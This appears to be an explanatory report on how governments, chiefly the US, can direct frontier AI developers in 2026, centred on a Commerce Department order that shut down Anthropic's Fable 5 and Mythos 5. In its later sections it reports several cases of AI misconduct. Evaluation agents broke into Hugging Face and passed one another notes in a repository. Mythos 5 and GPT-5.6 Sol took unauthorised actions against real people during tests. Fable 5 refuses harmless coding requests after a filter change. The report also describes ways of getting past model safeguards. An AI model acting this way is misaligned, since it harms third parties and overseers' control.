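# Frontier AI models and their ties to governments

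## What is a frontier model, and what counts as a tie to a state?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. In December 2026 the term covers systems such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, which write software, answer questions and work through scientific problems with little supervision. The few companies that build these models are nearly all in the United States and China. Each works under a government that has some means of directing, stopping, inspecting or influencing it, and any such means counts as a state tie.

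### Training, running and releasing a model

A model's developer is the company or institution that makes it, mostly through training. Computers process a very large body of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how it responds to requests. SK Telecom and its partners trained A.X K1, a South Korean model somewhat below the frontier. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the model has 519 billion weights and was trained on about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. The leading American developers use far more chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists a 2025 plan by Elon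 Musk's company xAI for 550,000 newer Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis.

After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A large model needs many chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of twenty H200 chips, and answering questions requires additional memory. The computing power used to train and run models is usually called compute.

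Developers release models in two ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through a service, so it can see what users ask and end their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. A government order to the developer of a closed model can therefore affect every user at once. The same order to an open-weight developer stops its own service and future releases, but does not affect copies already downloaded.

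### The leading developers and the gap between them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, lead the field, followed by Meta and xAI. The strongest Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Zhipu (GLM) and Tencent (Hy). Mistral, in France, is the best-known developer outside the United States and China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China.

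The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test, and one of the most widely used tests changed in October. The company Artificial Analysis runs models through a common set of tasks and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) gives the current scores: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place. Yet in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of the leader.

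On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced several tasks and moved 60 percent of the index to private questions or withheld answers, which are harder for a developer to train on. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Then the American companies released stronger models, and the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro grew to 18. 祁 thinks the new tasks, which give more weight to long software and research jobs, revealed a difference that the old ones did not. That is plausible, but it also means that the July and December figures are not directly comparable.

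Other measures show a smaller gap. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. On the site Arena, people vote between anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from late November, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on Arena with 1527 points and Kimi K3, the highest Chinese entry, 22nd with 1488. Under the standard Elo formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the leader in about 56 percent of pairings. However, votes reflect taste as much as ability, and many everyday questions are probably too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

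A lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Six to nine months is a reasonable working estimate for now.

No good figure exists for how far behind the rest of the world is. CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, includes Mistral Large 4, which passed none of its attempts. But Kimi K3 also passed none, and the best American model passed only 10.8 percent, so the test is too hard to show how far behind Mistral is.

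### How concentrated the computing power is

Most writers quote CNAS's figure that the United States and China have 90 percent of the compute for building and running frontier models. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, which added up the performance of all the AI computer clusters it knew of as of May 2025 and sorted them by location. The United States had 74.5 percent, China 14.1 percent and the European Union 4.8 percent. The US and Chinese shares add up to 88.6 percent, which CNAS rounded up to 90, and the data are a year and a half old.

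It also rests on a list that Epoch estimates covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, including less than 4 percent of Google's own chips and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound.

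The figure's meaning has shifted as others have repeated it. CNAS writes that the compute is *in* the two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing CNAS, write that the two countries *control* it, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same verb for the American share. Epoch measured only location and points out that developers abroad can rent many of these clusters through cloud services.

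In October 2026 Epoch AI tried another method, using customs records. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on the study. 何 adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but that they are weaker, partly because of export controls.

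Who owns AI compute may matter more for state ties than where it is located, because a government can give orders to a domestic company about its machines abroad. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate make up about a third of all the compute in China. Including them would raise the Chinese share by roughly half.

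None of these figures measures *frontier* compute specifically. Most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers, as Epoch AI argued in May, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent what they use. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* comes closer by adding up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database of notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. The exact shares are uncertain, but by every method the United States has by far the most, China is second, and other countries have little.

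Governments own relatively little of this hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of it rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. A state that wants to influence a frontier model therefore usually has to work through a company it does not own.

### Five kinds of tie

It can do so in five main ways.

1. The law of the home country. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.
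2. Supplies that a state can withhold, such as chips, cloud services or chipmaking machines. Chinese developers have had to buy chips like Nvidia's H20, which, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia designed around American export controls.
3. State money, where a government is a developer's customer, owner or funder. South Korea's science ministry gave grants towards A.X K1, one of many "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments pay for AI capacity at home.
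4. Duties to report, to submit to tests or to obtain consent. China has a registration regime for algorithms, which CSET lists beside the European Union's AI Act as an example of how far national rules diverge.
5. Rules on what a model may say. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values".

A single act can involve several of these. For example, a defence ministry's contract to buy a model may specify tasks the model must not refuse, so the contract covers both a sale and a rule on the model's behaviour.

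The list sorts ties by their means, but ties also differ in purpose, and people often confuse national security with political accountability. Some ties serve national security, as when a government wants a model for its armed forces or wants to keep it from an adversary. Others make a developer answer to legislators, regulators, courts or a ruling party, which is political accountability. A developer could refuse every military contract and still have to defend itself in court when its product harms someone, while another could sell to an intelligence agency under terms so secret that no legislator asks about them. Someone who wants AI companies to be "independent of the state" may mean only the military, and might still want the companies to answer to courts.

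### Power held and power used

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the government's power to cut foreigners off from frontier models, which until then had been a theoretical risk for most users. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the two affected models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that these customers had no contractual remedy. They treat the episode as proof that the states where frontier developers are based have both the legal power and the political will to decide who uses these systems. A developer's good record is relevant only to the political will.

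A state can have power over a model without ever having used it. Tarn, an invented developer in Oslo, has trained a strong model on Nvidia chips that it rents from an American cloud company. It has no government customers and has never had an order from any ministry, so its founders can truthfully say that no state has interfered with the model. But they are wrong when they tell investors that no state can. Norway's parliament could pass a law on what Tarn may release, and the American government could require a licence for Tarn's use of the chips or order the cloud company to close Tarn's account. If such an order came in March, it would no longer be true that no state had interfered, but the claim that no state could was false even before the order.

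The two claims also need different evidence. Checking the first means looking at what has happened, though that record may be incomplete because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. Checking the second means examining the laws that apply to Tarn and the suppliers it could not replace. A power can also have effects without being used. If Tarn drops a feature because it fears losing its cloud account, the model has changed even though no government has acted.

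Unused powers should be judged by their strength, because every company is subject to some legislature and would otherwise count as "within a state's reach." Strength depends on how fast the government can act, how many people have to agree, whether a court can stop it, and what the government would lose by going ahead. A Norwegian statute would take months and a public debate, whereas in June a single department acted and users lost the models at short notice.

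### Weaponized interdependence

Tarn's trouble with its cloud company is an example of a general pattern that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, internet traffic and many supply chains run through a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. Dependence is then lopsided, which undermines a common hope that globalisation would restrain states because each would hurt itself by breaking the connection. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

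Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In their account, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can put the hub to use, and some host states lack them.

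CSET already uses the phrase to describe the position in AI of every country outside the United States and China. Closed frontier models fit the chokepoint half very well, and the June order is a plain example. The evidence for the watching half is more indirect. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to break into about thirty organisations, an episode Woodward and Rogoyski describe at length. The group was a customer, and its requests ran through Anthropic's service. A government with authority over such a company could demand the same view of what foreign users are doing, whether or not any has done so.

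Chips are also a hub, but neither the United States nor China has the whole supply chain at home. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas, according to CNAS, and the packaging plants are in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that a shock to semiconductor supply would threaten China 2.7 times as much as the United States.

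## What can the US government order an American developer to do?

The US government can order an American developer to block foreigners from using a model, and in June 2026 it did so in one afternoon. It can also demand customers' data and require a developer to fill government orders first. Congress has passed no general law on who may use frontier models, so officials rely on older statutes about sensitive technology, wartime production, sanctions and surveillance. These statutes apply imperfectly to a model on a server, and the June dispute ended before a court could rule on how far they reach.

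### The main powers

| Power | What triggers it | What it can compel | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) and its regulations | A sensitive item, or a risky buyer or use | A licence before the item goes to a foreign country or person | Other departments review licence applications; courts have a narrow role |
| Is-informed letter | The Commerce Department sees a risk in one company's exports | The same licence, from the moment the letter arrives | No other department has to agree; courts have the same narrow role |
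| Deemed-export rule | Controlled technology reaches a foreigner inside the United States | A licence, as if the company had sent it to that person's country | As for other exports |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president finds a national defence need | Priority for government orders; answers to surveys of industry | Courts; Congress, when it renews the act |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | An end to dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Courts; Congress can end the emergency by law |
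| CLOUD Act (2018) | A criminal investigation | Customers' data, wherever the company stores it | A judge issues the warrant; the company can object in court |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (2008) | A search for foreign intelligence about non-Americans abroad | Help in collecting their communications | A secret court approves the yearly programme, but not each target |

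A separate body of law lets the government bar a supplier from its contracts as a supply-chain risk.

### How export controls work

Export controls are the strongest of these powers over a frontier model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and companies need a licence to send many of them to certain countries. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the recipe for making an advanced chip. A person who deliberately exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years.

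Under the deemed-export rule, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If a chip company in California shows a restricted manufacturing process to an Indian engineer who is there on a work visa, it has exported the process to India. The company needs a licence if sending the process to India would require one. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign under the rule.

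BIS normally changes its requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also impose a requirement on a single company, immediately and in private, by sending an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often a first step towards a public rule. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

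The checks on such a letter are weak. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that they do not have to approve an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026). Congress also exempted the export control act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to ask courts to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have much more trouble getting a judge to decide whether the danger was real.

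### Production, emergencies and data

The Defense Production Act is the closest the government has to a power to make a developer do something, rather than stop doing it. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for time on an existing model, the developer would probably have to serve it before other customers. It is less clear that the developer would have to fill an order for a version of the model without its safeguards, because the act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Neither the act nor its regulations settle whether that version is a product the developer doesn't sell, as the developer would argue, or the same product with a layer removed, as the government would.

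The act also lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to issue an order requiring developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Most American sanctions are based on emergency economic powers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, lists these powers among the authorities that might apply to AI. A president could probably use them to forbid a developer from dealing with a particular foreign company or country. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first orders against TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

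The last two powers in the table let the government obtain data about a developer's customers but give it no control over the model. Under the CLOUD Act, a US warrant can reach a French company's conversations with an American model even if they are stored on a server in Frankfurt, provided the developer can retrieve them. Section 702 doesn't require a warrant for each person, but its only permitted targets are foreigners abroad. Both laws apply to companies that store or process data for the public, which very likely includes developers that sell access to a model. How much the government could obtain depends on what data the developer keeps, whatever its reason for keeping it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data from that model for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable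 5* (2026).

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws.

At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. This included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

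The ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can usually tell which country a request comes from, but that would not have been enough, since the order covered a Canadian in Ohio as well as one in Toronto. Reddie notes in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it affected American customers too. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. If it collects this information, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the government would face fewer complaints at home.

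Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that gave access to the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

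Officials may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that they acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain an export control better than a faulty safeguard does, because a faulty safeguard helps criminals in the United States as much as criminals abroad.

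Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws listed in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no developer could release a new frontier model.

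The company was testing its own product, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and they suggest that the demonstrated cases were minor. They cannot show how much further a skilled attacker might have taken the technique. Anthropic says the technique gave access to none of Mythos's special abilities. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check its more alarming account.

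The two sides also gave different impressions of what the government's own testers thought. Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks, and said such assessments happen at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI was worried about one gap in a strong system, though a worldwide ban would then have been a severe response.

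Rozenshtein mentions the less flattering possibility that the order was part of a campaign to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This supports that explanation but does not show why Commerce acted.

### How the order ended

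On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could approve its users by name. On 30 June Commerce removed the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, which had been unavailable to the public for 18 days.

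By then Anthropic had added a new classifier to Fable 5, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 now also refuses more harmless coding requests as a result. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside official testers, a large amount of compute for government research, and its reports on hackers before publication.

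An export control cannot directly compel any of this. Legally, BIS could only forbid Anthropic to provide access without a licence. But Anthropic lost its best product for as long as the order lasted, which let the government bargain for changes to the model. It is hard to say how much the government gained this way, because Anthropic had been giving official testers early access for nearly two years and may have offered some of those gains anyway.

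*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) was harsher, describing the administration's handling of powerful AI as volatile.

### Was the order lawful?

Before anyone outside had seen the letter, Just Security expected it to rest on Commerce's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's late-June note, reports that the letter cited two other grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that authorises interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in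 countries such as China and Russia.

Either ground applies only if Anthropic was exporting something the law covers. Rozenshtein identifies three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

Export controls apply most easily to weights, because sending the file abroad looks much like sending any other controlled technology. A short-lived rule from 2025 put some weights on the control list. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them. The company presumably needed some of those employees to fix the safeguards.

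Some of the models' answers might also count as controlled technology. If Fable 5 explains to a user in another country how to build a hacking tool that is itself on the control list, that explanation arguably qualifies. Most answers do not, so to ban all of them Commerce would have to argue that the safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous ones. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify the controlled items that the models could help someone develop, produce or use.

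The order as written covered all access, including remote use, where the government's position is weakest. A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a server and gets an answer back, as with any online software. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this is not an export as long as the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have it.

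The government can answer that an agency may change its mind about an old opinion, and that judges are often reluctant to read much into a bill that has not become law. Reddie also presents, without endorsing, the practical argument that if a foreigner can get the full benefit of a model without holding a copy, a law that covers only copies misses what matters. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* replies, in effect, that export law assumes a particular item passes from one party to another, whereas a model is a service that anyone can call at any time. The practical argument is a good reason for Congress to pass a new law, but a much weaker reason to think the present one already covers remote use.

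Both of the letter's specific grounds also have problems. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against all foreigners. Under the section on emerging technologies, the president is supposed to identify those technologies through a process that includes several departments and public comment, but Kessler said no other department had to review the letter. Commerce could point out that it named AI as a candidate in 2018, when it first asked for comments on such technologies, but "AI" is a very broad category to use as the basis for controlling two products.

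Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter and before its grounds were public, called the legal basis plausible. That seems right for a control on the weights. But given the old opinions and the pending bill, a court free to decide whether the government could ban all foreign use would more likely than not have ruled that it could not.

No court ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both the export control act and the emergency powers act. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI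 Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic never sued over the order. HSF Kramer advises other companies that negotiation may work faster than litigation. That is sensible for each company, but it means that courts may not rule on the next order either.

### How allies reacted

The order came three days before a summit of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, opened in France. Newsday reported that President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks at the summit on giving access to trusted partners, with Macron pressing for Europe to be included. He did not ask for the models to go to everyone. Nine days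 later, Lutnick's second letter also used the phrase "trusted partners", though Anthropic describes the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as American.

The European Commission objected mainly to being treated like an adversary. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman challenging reporters to name a more trusted partner than Europe, and notes that the EU was then preparing to join an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that "tech sovereignty was never abstract". Canada's leader drew a similar lesson about relying on a few American companies, according to Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. But an alternative is still far off, as the same article reports that investors valued Anthropic at roughly 40 times as much as Mistral.

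Many Europeans spoke of a "kill switch", a means for Washington to turn off technology that its allies depend on. *The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that reading. The models also became unavailable in the United States, and the ban probably applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool available. This argument about the motive is persuasive, but the motive makes little difference to a hospital in Lyon that loses its software, and officials who did want to cut off France could use the same kind of letter.

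The order may also have worked against American aims. The administration's 2025 AI plan was to have allies build on American technology. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend their systems and helped Chinese competitors.

### After the order

BIS has since issued a public rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, but it concerns chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the licence requirement applies to the chip, BIS can limit remote use without claiming that it is an export. That approach is harder to apply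 to a closed model, because its developer ships nothing abroad.

It therefore remains unclear whether the law covers access to a model, and developers still face the threat of another letter. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a review of new models that is supposed to be voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers have now seen that the bureau can restrict a model's spread if they do not cooperate. In late June, OpenAI had already limited the first release of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any public order.

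## Who reviews a model before release, and to whom do developers answer?

No US law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model, but the leading American developers give federal officials early access. In the summer of 2026, officials used voluntary agreements and private requests to influence when new models came out and who could use them. These agreements and requests carried more weight after the June export order against Anthropic. The binding rules written for frontier models come from California and the European Union, and New York's take effect in January.

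### The testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated theirs. Meta is not among the five companies, although SecureWorld reports that every major American developer now takes part.

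These agreements give CAISI's staff access to models before their public release. Developers sometimes provide a version with weaker safeguards, because the usual ones can block answers that testers need to assess, such as those about nerve agents. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May. In earlier work with Anthropic, it found that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

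CAISI has no permanent basis in law and cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, whatever its findings. It also has little protection from the White House. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. CAISI can give useful technical advice, but it would struggle to defend an unwelcome finding about a company that the White House favours, or a reassuring one about a company that it does not.

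Developers have commercial reasons to take part. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that doing so makes a developer look responsible and stimulates demand for security products.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second, broader review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a reversal, since Trump had revoked President Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had shelved an earlier draft. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the draft would have required developers to provide access 90 days before release, and that aides had to persuade Trump that the government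 could not put off a framework indefinitely.

The signed order provides for a review of up to 30 days, but only if the developer agrees. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the order's assurance that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models the review covers. The tests used for that decision may be classified.

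The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they went through the resulting framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Most public information about it comes from people familiar with the meeting, whose accounts Nolan (2026) collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

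By those accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term. Under the framework, developers should submit a model as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies then examine it in a high-security environment, with a detailed log of who uses it. The news site Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during this period. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would hinder a company that uses its newest model for its own research. The phrase could also refer to government employees.

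Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although Alibaba and DeepSeek were unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. The omission matters more to American companies that publish weights, some of which fear that customers will prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved.

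A bigger weakness is the timing. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch may catch a dangerous product before it is sold, but it does little about the danger the model poses inside the company during the preceding months of internal use. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

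Critics have mostly attacked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group led by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

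Officials have good reason to keep some of the review secret. If they published their exact tests of hacking skill, developers could train models to do well or badly on them. But this risk does not justify hiding which models the review covers, who gets early access to them, or what happens when officials object to a launch.

### Requests without an order

Officials were already going further than the order allowed for. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and OpenAI did not name them. The company said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI complied but objected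 publicly, saying that government control over who gets a model should not become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on 9 July.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who got the model with "No law. No process. No oversight." She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give the job to a civilian agency.

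The practice continued after the launch of Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives selected organisations early use of their strongest cybersecurity models, and until the summer each company chose the members itself. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now made that choice, and the White House replied that participation is voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House also denies that it approves releases, and the text of the June order supports that denial.

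The White House is right that customer approval is legally voluntary, since no statute requires a developer to submit a customer list. But refusing had become risky, because Anthropic had just lost its best models under the June order. The arrangement therefore looks voluntary in roughly the way that a settlement with a much stronger opponent is. A court would also have less to examine than if the government had issued an order, because the government can say that the company agreed.

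Officials have reportedly also asked developers to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI, the British government's testing body, does. UK AISI has no legal right to early access, so it depends on the developers' consent, and going second would leave it less time to test before a launch. With less time, it could miss problems that other testers don't find. Nolan reports that in UK AISI's July evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

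A request in December concerned research rather than a release. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave anything further to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

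So developers can refuse at least part of a request, though perhaps only when two of them answer together. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in making this request. It has a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous findings from criminals and foreign governments, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful to it.

### The September accord

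On 29 September Trump and a group of executives signed a two-page document at the White House. It goes by two names in the press, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.)

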